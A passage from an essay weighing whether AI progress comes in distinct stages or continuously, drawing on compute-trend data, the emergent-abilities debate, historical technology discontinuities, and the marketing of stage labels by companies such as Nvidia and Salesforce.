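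Yao and Sutskever both see a turning point, but they disagree about how well the existing recipe works. Yao thinks it works so well that a clever new method for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without being aimed at that task. Sutskever thinks the recipe produces models that generalise far worse than people do, and that fixing this will take new ideas. Both were trying to explain why models with excellent test scores had changed the economy so little. Yao blames the tests, which usually give a model separate tasks with no human involved and no chance to get better at the job. Sutskever's explanation is poor generalisation, made worse by researchers who design training with the tests in mind. If better tests and the existing recipe are enough to produce widely useful agents, Yao's boundary will look right.

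Sutskever's claim is also milder than the interview's title. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. A lack of ideas could therefore be what keeps AI from learning as well as people do, even if it doesn't limit next year's benchmark scores.

### Eras in the compute record

These accounts rest largely on experienced people's judgment. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Jaime Sevilla and co-authors, 2022) instead identifies eras from estimates of the compute used to train 123 milestone systems. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the improvement in chips. In the Deep Learning Era that followed, it doubled about every six months. The paper tentatively identifies a Large-Scale Era from late 2015, when companies began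 training some models with 10 to 100 times more compute than was usual. Training compute for these larger models doubled about every ten months.

Later analysis has weakened the case for the second of these boundaries. In May 2024 Epoch AI, the research group that Sevilla helped to found, repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. Across all notable models since 2010, training compute had grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and adding a jump or a change of slope did not reliably fit the data better than a single exponential curve. Epoch AI also simplified its definition of the frontier to the ten models with the most training compute at any given time. Growth in that group had slowed to a factor of about 4.2 a year after 2018. The supposed new era of scale therefore now looks more like a slowdown, which could have begun any time between late 2016 and the middle of 2019.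 The result also depends on whether the data include two versions of AlphaGo, which used vast amounts of compute to play games against themselves.

Epoch AI still finds a marked change in growth around 2010, which supports a stage boundary there. The overall trend since then has been very even. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in notable models at 4.4 times a year since 2010, a period that includes AlexNet, the transformer, ChatGPT and the first reasoning models.

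This is weaker evidence against stages than it might seem, because total compute doesn't show what developers use it for. If a laboratory moved half its compute from pretraining to RL, the total would stay the same. Epoch AI also tentatively attributes the slowdown to a change in constraints. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond roughly 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer. If that is right, a change of constraint can slow growth, and anyone who looks only for accelerations will miss it.

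### What counts as a new paradigm

Most of these writers call the thing that changes a "paradigm". The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the word its modern meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and he set strict conditions for a change of paradigm. In his account, scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework set up by an admired achievement, which they use as a model. If enough important puzzles remain unsolved, scientists lose confidence in the framework, and a rival may replace it. The rival must offer a concrete achievement that others can copy. It also changes which problems matter and what counts as solving one, so supporters of the two frameworks often misunderstand each other.

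Kuhn was writing about science, and engineers can adopt a new technique without giving up a belief. The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted his idea to technology in a 1982 article in *Research Policy*. Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected problems using selected scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the ordinary progress engineers make within a paradigm by improving the trade-offs it defines as important, such as speed against cost. Continuous change is movement along a trajectory, and discontinuous change usually means a new paradigm. Dosi expected a new paradigm to appear when science opened up a new route or when progress along the old trajectory became difficult. His main case was the semiconductor industry. Engineers could have improved vacuum tubes for decades without arriving at the transistor.

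Dosi's version suits AI better because it allows for both steady progress and breaks. It also sets a usable test, which the move from handwritten rules to statistical learning easily meets. Probability replaced logic as the main principle, large collections of data became the essential material, and accuracy on unseen examples became the standard of success. The move also comes fairly close to meeting Kuhn's stricter test, because researchers changed their minds about what a good result was.

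Reasoning models are harder to classify. Developers kept the same kind of network, the same chips and the pretraining, but added a great deal of RL. They can now get a better answer by letting a model work for longer instead of building a bigger one. On a strict reading of Dosi, this is a new direction within the existing paradigm. Silver and Sutton would reply that the source of the data has changed, and that data matters most. The strict reading seems better for the first reasoning models, but an agent that learned mainly from its own experience over several years would be a much stronger candidate for a new paradigm.

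Many writers on AI use these terms far more loosely. Baciak and colleagues, whose five eras begin with Turing and the first neural models, also use "paradigm" for methods of fine-tuning language models that each dominated for 12 to 18 months. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses "normal science" to mean steady progress that simple scaling models can forecast. Kuhn's normal science need not be forecastable, because the term describes what scientists take for granted and not how fast they advance. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander answers people who say that human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He asks how much of a new paradigm it needs, and lists landmark discoveries from neural networks in the 1950s to test-time compute in 2024. His question is sensible for forecasting, but his list treats the transformer and the chatbot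 as the same kind of event. Genewein and colleagues stay closer to Dosi by listing paradigm shifts and scaling as separate routes to superintelligence.

Using "paradigm" loosely makes the case for stages look stronger than it is. If every influential technique counts as a paradigm, AI has had many, but so has every other branch of engineering.

### Whose boundary, and in which field

The schemes do roughly agree on one recent date, around 2020. Sutskever starts the age of scaling in 2020, with GPT-3 and the discovery that results improved predictably with scale. Silver and Sutton don't date their eras in the text, but TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* dates the start of their era of human data to GPT-3. Yao thinks GPT-2 or GPT-3 supplied the knowledge that RL had lacked. Epoch AI finds that the largest language models caught up with the largest models of any kind around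 the middle of 2020. This agreement among people with different theories, and with Epoch AI's measurements, is the best evidence in this group for a real change after 2012.

They agree much less about the newest boundary, and each of them puts it close to home.

| Scheme | What used to hold AI back | What holds it back now | The author's own work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchbury's third wave | Labour of writing rules, then need for huge datasets | Systems' poor grasp of context | DARPA's research programs |
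| Silver and Sutton | Gap between simulators and real problems | Supply of useful human data | Reinforcement learning |
| Sutskever | Compute | Ideas | Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up |
| Yao | Methods | Choosing and measuring the right tasks | Language-model agents and ways of testing them |

DARPA's 2018 slides present the waves alongside a plan to invest more than $2 billion in "next-generation AI". Silver and Sutton's chart of the eras plots the share of the field's effort spent on RL, so the years when most researchers worked on something else appear as a dip. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company built on the idea. Sutskever described his company as "squarely an 'age of research' company". It had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and would benefit if compute no longer determined which companies win.

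An author's self-interest is a reason for caution about a claimed stage, but it doesn't refute the claim. Researchers tend to work on whatever they think is holding the field back, so one who had correctly identified the constraint would look just as self-interested. It helps to ask whether the author would have made the same claim even if nothing had changed. Sutton has worked on RL since the 1980s, so his enthusiasm for it in 2025 is weak evidence of a change that year. Sutskever's view is more informative because he co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and is now announcing the end of the age it began.

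Defenders of stages can reasonably explain the disagreement about dates by noting that different constraints can limit progress in different subfields at the same time. Around 2016, game-playing programs could generate unlimited data for themselves, while image recognition depended on people labelling photographs, so "era of simulation" is a fair name for that period in game playing but not in image recognition. Smaller fields also have their own stages. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a survey of tools that help people see and steer what a model is learning, divides its decade into 2016–2018, 2019–2021 and 2022–2025, with no new period for the arrival of reasoning models. In the first period people mostly guided models through parameters, labels and code, and by the third they could also write instructions in plain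 language.

If boundaries are local, as the reply claims, AI as a whole may have no single sequence of stages, only several sequences that occasionally line up, as they did around 2012 and 2020. The reply also does not resolve the disagreement over 2025, because Silver, Sutskever and Yao were all talking mainly about large language models in the same few months. Sutskever's scheme also fits badly with a fixed order, because his ages alternate, and a second age of research implies that there could be a second age of scaling.

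### The case for sudden jumps

Baciak and colleagues make a much stronger claim than any of these writers. They propose a theory of punctuated equilibrium and offer a formula for finding the sudden transitions. If *pᵢ* is the share of all AI use that goes to system *i*, the entropy of the distribution is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*. Entropy is high when many systems share the market and low when one dominates. A transition occurs when *H* rises faster than some critical rate.

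They never set the critical rate or calculate *H* from real data, leaving the calibration to later work, but they write that ChatGPT's launch and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 far exceeded the threshold. The formula may also miss the transitions it is meant to detect. Suppose ten systems have equal shares, so that *H* is about 2.3. If a new system then takes 91% of the market and nine others keep 1% each, *H* falls to about 0.5. The dominance of one new method would therefore register as the opposite of a transition, except perhaps briefly while old and new methods shared the market.

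Apart from AlexNet and the transformer, the boundaries have weak support. The symbolic era ends in 1986 with the collapse of expert systems, but by Haigh's count, attendance at AI conferences peaked that year. Baciak and colleagues concede that ChatGPT was mainly a new way of packaging a model. They date their latest epoch from the release of o1 in September 2024, yet call R1, released four months later, its defining event. Their evidence for R1's importance is largely its low cost and the $589 billion in market value that Nvidia lost in a day.

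Baciak and colleagues rely on two sources of measured evidence. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 or 16 a year afterwards. Kwa and colleagues found that the doubling time for the length of software task AI can complete on its own fell from seven months to four in 2024. Both results indicate a speed-up that year, but the index's break in April 2024 matches none of the paper's boundaries, falling 17 months after ChatGPT and five months before o1. Baciak and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning models were one part of a broader shift. That could be true, but the curves also have the wrong shape for their theory of punctuated equilibrium, which predicts a jump between two flat lines. Both measures instead show steady progress followed by faster steady progress.

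## The case that progress is continuous

On the continuity view, AI improves steadily through more compute, more data and small refinements that mostly go unnoticed outside the laboratory, and people tend to date a new stage from when a system became useful to them. A programmer might choose the year a model could first fix a bug unaided, while a translator might choose a different year. Each is identifying when AI became good enough for their own work, and the technology need not have changed abruptly at that point.

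This view has to explain why so many people remember a sudden arrival. Simple arithmetic can do much of that.

### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must go right. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes the task with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.8% it succeeds 90% of the time. The error rate per step fell fivefold each time, from 5% to 1% to 0.2%, but over those two improvements the user sees the tool go from almost always failing to usually working.

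Tasks of other lengths become feasible at other times, as the table shows for four error rates.

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.04% | 99.6% | 98% | 82% |

Someone whose projects take 500 steps would date the start of the "agent era" at least one improvement later than someone whose chores take 50 steps. This may partly explain why stage models disagree about when agents arrived.

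Real errors are not independent, though. A model that checks its work can recover from a slip, and a misunderstanding at the start can ruin everything after it. The calculation also doesn't explain why the error rate fell. A fivefold cut could come from a larger training run or a new training method, and the user's experience would be the same either way.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

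Wei, Tay and colleagues presented the best-known evidence of real jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's scores on a simple arithmetic test stayed close to zero as the model grew, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights). On MMLU, a set of tests in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

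Results on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, support the continuity view. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of network. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a redesign. A specialist in 2020 could reasonably have expected the task to require a new method, but a bigger model was enough.

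In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates the jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the chance of getting one token right improves smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative.

A test that requires all *L* tokens of an answer to be correct then gives a score of about *p*^*L*, the same calculation as for the 50-step task. If the researcher counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls gradually as the model grows.

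Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers in this way, and the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

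A metric that gives partial credit can also mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. A metric that gives this answer nearly full marks may produce a smooth curve because it no longer measures arithmetic.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Du and co-authors, who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU stayed near chance until the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The scores then rose abruptly, even on metrics that gave credit for partial confidence in the right answer. In 2025 Gu and co-authors mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models abruptly began to memorise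 them once the models exceeded a certain size. They measured this with prediction loss, which has no cutoff between right and wrong answers.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. One set of its experiments, summarised by Berti and colleagues, trained at least 200 small models at each size, varying the random seed. Near the size where an ability appeared, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that had learned it rose gradually with size. A laboratory that trains only one model of each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports something similar within single training runs. In models of up to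 410 million parameters, abilities appeared suddenly and at random moments, when the network learned which earlier words to attend to for that task.

When researchers pool many models, the jumps tend to disappear. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, though some of the continuous curves wavered or declined at large sizes. An ability can probably appear abruptly in one model while the average over many abilities and models changes smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't say which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

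This dispute is less relevant to stages than it seems. Wei and Schaeffer both mainly compared models of different sizes built by much the same method. A real jump between such models would be an abrupt change in ability without a new method. That would be a problem for the continuity view, but it wouldn't support the idea that stages are changes of method.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size like the degrees on a thermometer. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. His example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that one update added more than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was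 a little over one doubling. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore weaker evidence of continuity than it looks, because its straightness depends on the choice of scale.

### Surges or a rising tide in office work

A direct way to avoid some of these problems is to ask workers whether they could use what a model produced. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale to find out how automation is likely to arrive. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve on short and long tasks together. Which pattern occurs depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, each improvement moves tasks in a narrow range of lengths from failure to success.

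The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to turn them into short examples that contained all the necessary information. Each example went to five of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager could accept the work without edits. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

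Across all models, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The best models succeeded on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The research group called crashing waves "the exception, not the rule" when it announced the study in April, in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026).

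That result supports the continuity view but not the threshold arithmetic above. If a task ten times as long consisted of ten times as many independent steps, a success rate of 60% would fall to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Mertens and colleagues found that it fell only to about 53%. On METR's software tasks, where they estimate a slope four times as steep, it would fall to about 34%. Small errors evidently do not accumulate in a memo as they do in a program, and the arithmetic explains sudden arrivals much better in software than in most office work.

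The first reasoning models also came out during this period, and separate estimates for each quarter stay close to a steady trend. This is evidence against a visible break in late 2024, at least for these tasks. But the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files, using other software or asking anyone a question. Those restrictions exclude much of what agents do and probably limit the benefit of long reasoning. That fits o1-preview's early results, which showed large gains in mathematics but not in some kinds of writing.

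Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will do most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. They treat this as an upper bound because it assumes that recent growth continues. Continuous progress can still be fast enough to cause trouble, but it should be visible several years ahead.

### How often technologies jump

If other technologies rarely advance in jumps, there is reason to doubt claims of sudden stages in AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for jumps in the history of technology. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the past trend, and measures it in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. If a new machine raises it to 800 five years later, 100 years of progress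 at the old rate has taken only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything over 10 years as substantial and anything over 100 as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the new point clearly lies outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. On average, large and robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that people already suspected of having discontinuities. A follow-up, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, counted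 12 big discontinuities in 50 technologies and guessed that about four would qualify as large and robust.

Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the previous trend in image recognition, though that trend covered just two years of contest results, so the extrapolation is shaky. It is still striking that AlexNet barely registers as a jump, since it has perhaps the best claim of any stage boundary to be a turning point in method. A single year's error rate would not capture much of how AlexNet changed the way researchers built systems and what they worked on next.

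Changes in the rate of progress may be a better sign. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump often begins a faster trend, and anyone who judges the jump only by its size will underestimate it.

### Methods, products and adoption

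In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that shifts the argument from AI's abilities to its effects. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will shape AI and absorb it gradually, and they expect its largest economic effects to take decades. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

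People who argue that progress is continuous reach this conclusion by separating advances in methods from the applications companies build with them, and both from adoption. Each moves at its own speed. A laboratory can improve a method in months. Making it reliable enough for a hospital takes longer, and organisations then have to change how they work. The usual comparison is with factories, which gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners rebuilt the production line around electric power.

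This distinction explains much of the confusion about dates. The "chatbot stage" began around 2020 if we date it by method, since GPT-3 already had the basic recipe, and in November 2022 if we date it by product. Dating it by adoption would put it later still, and the date would vary by profession. Mertens and colleagues also note that their survey gave models all the information they needed, whereas a real employer might find that information difficult or expensive to assemble.

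But the essay is a better argument for gradual effects than for smooth progress in capability. Even if a laboratory discovered a radically better method tomorrow, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about how slowly hospitals would adopt it. The comparison with electricity may also be too cautious, because an office worker can try a new model on the day of its release, while a factory owner could not try a new building. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that trying a tool is not the same as reorganising a firm around it.

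Other writers describe the same history as both a continuous trend and a series of stages. Makrehchi, for example, presents AI as an extension of fifty years of computing, but divides those years into personal computers, the internet, mobile networks and AI.

### A smooth total made from different methods

A technology's progress often follows an S-curve. It is slow while people learn to use a new method, fast once the method works well, and slow again as the method nears its limit. If the next method speeds up as the last one slows down, overall progress can stay steady. The table gives an invented example with three methods. Each can contribute up to 100 points and runs three years behind the one before.

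| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Method B | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 |
| Method C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 |
| **Total** | 55 | 86 | 117 | 150 | 183 | 214 | 245 |

The total rises by 31 to 33 points every year. Method A supplies 23 of the 31 points gained between the first two years, but only one of the 31 gained between the last two, when method C supplies 23. The bottom row therefore shows that output was continuous, but not that the method stayed the same. A laboratory that never moved beyond method A would have stopped at 100.

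Defenders of continuity can reply that the example depends on convenient timing. If the methods arrived six years apart instead of three, the yearly gain would swing between roughly 10 and 24 points, and the stages would be obvious. Hundreds of small improvements explain a long, even trend more easily than a few large ones that happen to be well spaced. This is a good argument, but the spacing need not be luck, because companies have the most reason to look for a new method when the current one yields smaller gains. A slowdown in one method can therefore help bring about the next.

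The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a case where a new method did produce a discontinuity, but long after its invention. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not fly far. According to Grace, planes then gained speed and range gradually, while ships kept the Atlantic record because no plane could cross. In 1919, after sixteen years of improvement, a plane finally had the range, and it made the crossing about four times faster than the fastest liner.

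Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, model METR's time horizons with overlapping S-curves. They treat a model's horizon as the product of the base model's ability and a gain from training it to reason, each following its own S-curve. They prove that the product of several such curves, suitably staggered, can look exponential until the last one flattens. On their reading, progress in base models was levelling off by late 2024, just as reasoning training began to take over, so the apparent exponential trend would be the combined effect of two successive technologies.

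Their fit rests on only 15 leading models, and flexible curves can fit 15 points in many ways. They say they want to expose how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast of their own. Their simplest version, a single S-curve, passes its midpoint in June 2025, after which gains should shrink. Lewis's figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, neither of which was in their data, show a larger gain than any before, so this curve has already failed.

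Their account of how the trend arose could still be right even though the forecast failed. A third method may have taken over, or reasoning training may have had more room to improve than they estimated. The time horizons alone are not enough to tell which happened, because one method that keeps improving and several that replace each other can produce the same line. If the trend depends on new methods replacing old ones, anyone extending that line into the future is also assuming that somebody will find the next method in time.

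## The case that stage labels follow marketing

On the marketing view, a stage gets its name when somebody needs customers, funding or recruits. Training methods may still change, and measured progress may be fairly steady, but a new stage name is poor evidence that the technology has changed. If this view is right, new names should appear around product launches and funding drives, and the last stage in a scheme should look a lot like whatever its author is offering.

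### Artificial intelligence as a brand

Haigh applies this kind of argument to the name of the whole field. In *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he writes that artificial intelligence began as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used "to tie their work to lofty goals" and win research support. John McCarthy introduced the term in 1955, in the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. Haigh's slides, *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, quote McCarthy's later explanation that he wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the older study of control and feedback in machines and living things. McCarthy did not want to accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or have to argue with him.

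Haigh uses "brand" as a neutral term. A brand marks ownership and lets people judge a product by its name without examining it. It can also group things that have little else in common, and remain in use after the products it started with are gone.

His best example is route-finding. In 1968 the team programming Shakey, an early mobile robot, published A\*, a method for finding a path between two points. A\* counted as AI, and its three inventors became prominent in the field. Edsger Dijkstra had already developed a closely related method, but he had no connection to AI and nobody called his work AI. Since the techniques were so similar, the difference in label came from who did the work and where.

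The name has also moved between techniques. From the 1970s to the 1990s "AI" meant symbolic AI, and people working on neural networks used other terms, such as pattern recognition and machine learning. In the last decade they began calling their work AI again. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh finds this strange because the computer industry usually invents new names to make old ideas exciting, but here it attached an old name to new technology. He attributes this to science fiction, since the public had seen artificial intelligences in films for decades, whereas "large language model" sounded technical and unfamiliar.

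Haigh still accepts that methods changed, and calls the move to neural networks that train themselves on large datasets a "profound break" with the approaches behind earlier waves of hype. His comparison of twentieth- and twenty-first-century AI lists real differences, such as the shift from heuristic search to statistical prediction, alongside things that stayed the same, such as the hype. So the AI brand survived what was probably the largest change of method in the field's history. This makes names a bad guide to method, since very different methods can share a name and nearly identical ones can have different names.

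The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The researchers who wrote the Dartmouth proposal needed a label that would cover programming languages, neural networks, computational complexity and self-improving machines, and that would appeal to a funder. Today people use the same term for predicting the shapes of proteins, recommending products and matching photographs of faces. Bender thinks grouping these together is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests one flexible technology and lets the sellers of other systems benefit from the impression that a fluent chatbot makes. A lot of money depends on that impression. She cites figures that put global AI investment at $252.3 billion in 2024 and AI's share of US start-up funding at 64% in the first half of 2025.

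If Bender is right, the phrase "stages of AI" has a basic flaw, because stages require a single thing that passes through them. A protein-folding system, for example, was never a chatbot and is not turning into an agent.

Her argument is much weaker for the most recent stages, though. She describes AI systems as separate and purpose-built, which is fair for protein folding and face matching. But one language model can now translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry. Chatbots, reasoning models and agents are built in mostly the same way, so they could go through stages together even if "AI" as a whole can't.

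### What a promised stage does

A small branch of sociology studies how promises about technology work. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) suggest that scholars should study how people use claims about the future to gather resources, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, instead of trying to predict it. Such claims matter most before a technology is useful, when funders have little else to judge it by. They studied the transplanting of animal organs into humans, a field that promised a great deal but had no products in ordinary clinical use.

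*The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) reviews how promises about a technology attract support. Someone describes a possible future, and other people find reasons to take part in it. Their money and attention create what scholars call a protected space, in which developers can work for a while without showing results. Promises start high because modest ones wouldn't attract sponsors, so an inflated forecast needn't come from ignorance. Companies also use announcements to worry the customers of a rival technology.

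A stage label that began as marketing could bring about a real change of method, because predictions sometimes help make themselves true. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that chips would keep getting denser at a steady rate. Manufacturers believed him and paid for the research that kept them on schedule, which gave others a reason to believe him too. Similarly, if every laboratory thinks agents come next, each may hire people and build training tasks for agents, and agents may then arrive sooner.

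Pollock and Williams warn against taking this too far, because that would imply that any claim comes true if enough people repeat it. Brown and Michael likewise insist on distinguishing promises from outcomes, and note that the past is "littered with failed futures". They are also wary of the word "breakthrough", which reduces a long and uncertain process to a single moment. Giving a stage a start date has much the same effect.

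A category can also affect which companies get business, whatever the merits of their products. Pollock and Williams spent almost a year watching an English local council choose software for managing its dealings with the public. The council favoured a young company and asked Gartner, a large technology advisory firm, for its opinion. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company, which replied that Gartner had no category for what it offered. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into its obscurity, but the council still dropped the company.

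This is one case, and the council was already nervous about buying from an unknown firm. But it helps explain why a software company would want to call its product an agent once customers have set aside money for agents.

### The fifth generation of computers

Computing had numbered stages long before AI companies did. In the usual scheme, the first generation of computers used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, the third integrated circuits, and the fourth microprocessors. These labels refer to parts, so anyone could in principle open a machine and check. Sales still had some influence on the labels. Most accounts start the third generation with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, although it used small hybrid modules rather than fully integrated chips.

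Earlier generations of computers were named for components that already existed, but Japan's government named the fifth generation before anyone had built it, based on abilities its planners hoped for. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the project in 1982 with a ten-year plan. It promised computers with many processors working in parallel, which would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and converse with people in ordinary language.

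By 1992 the ministry had spent more than $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a programming language based on logic. Japanese manufacturers had little use for the machines, which needed special software, and ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster. The ministry eventually offered the software free to anyone, and a New York Times headline that June called the project Japan's "Lost Generation".

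The label was far more successful at raising money, though mostly for programs outside Japan. American and European governments responded with programs that had announced budgets of about $2.5 billion, five or six times what Japan spent. McDermott warned in 1984 of a possible AI winter, in a scenario that included the failure of the fifth generation. Haigh states in his slides that everything in that scenario had happened by 1989. That date is slightly early, since the Japanese project ran until 1992, but the description of how it ended is fair.

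The planners were right that AI would come to depend on parallel computing, but it became essential for training neural networks rather than running logic programs. The numbering of computer generations mostly stopped at five, which suggests that a label can fall out of use when the promise attached to it fails.

### Stages announced at product launches

In January 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opened the CES trade show in Las Vegas with a short history of AI. Nvidia's summary quotes him as starting with perception AI, which understands images, words and sounds, then moving through generative AI to "physical AI", which can reason, plan and act. Nvidia's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* adds an agentic AI stage before physical AI. Kinney (2025), in *NVIDIA charts a course from agentic AI to physical AI*, reports that Huang began with AlexNet and saw agents and robots as a "multi-trillion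 dollar opportunity".

The last stage matched what Nvidia was launching. At the same event Huang introduced Cosmos, a platform that generates realistic video to help developers train and test robots and self-driving cars. He called it a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics, according to TechInformed, and Fortune (2025) quotes his prediction that robotics would be the first industry of its kind worth several trillion dollars. Nvidia also launched graphics cards for gamers, which don't correspond to any stage. Since its chips run perception, generation, agents and robots, the company needs there to be a next stage but doesn't depend much on which one it is.

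Huang's stages work better as a list of markets than as an account of method. They do separate different tasks, since recognising a cat in a photograph is not the same as producing a photograph of a cat, and the second became practical later. But the deck's account of method is thin. It credits agentic AI to foundation models, distillation (training a small model to copy a larger one), prompting, long context and document retrieval. Most of these are ways of using or adapting an already trained model, and the list leaves out reinforcement learning.

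Stage and product match more closely at Salesforce, which presented its own product as the new stage. On September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, Salesforce announced Agentforce, which companies can use to build agents that answer customers' questions, qualify sales leads and improve marketing campaigns. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said that Agentforce "represents the Third Wave of AI" and went beyond copilots, meaning assistants that wait for a person's request. Benioff aimed for one billion agents by the end of 2025, but reaching that adoption target would not show whether the technology had changed.

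DARPA had been using "third wave" for years by then, and Benioff's third wave has only the number in common with DARPA's. In the two announcements of September 12, OpenAI described a new way of training a model, whereas Salesforce described what its customers could set up "with a few clicks".

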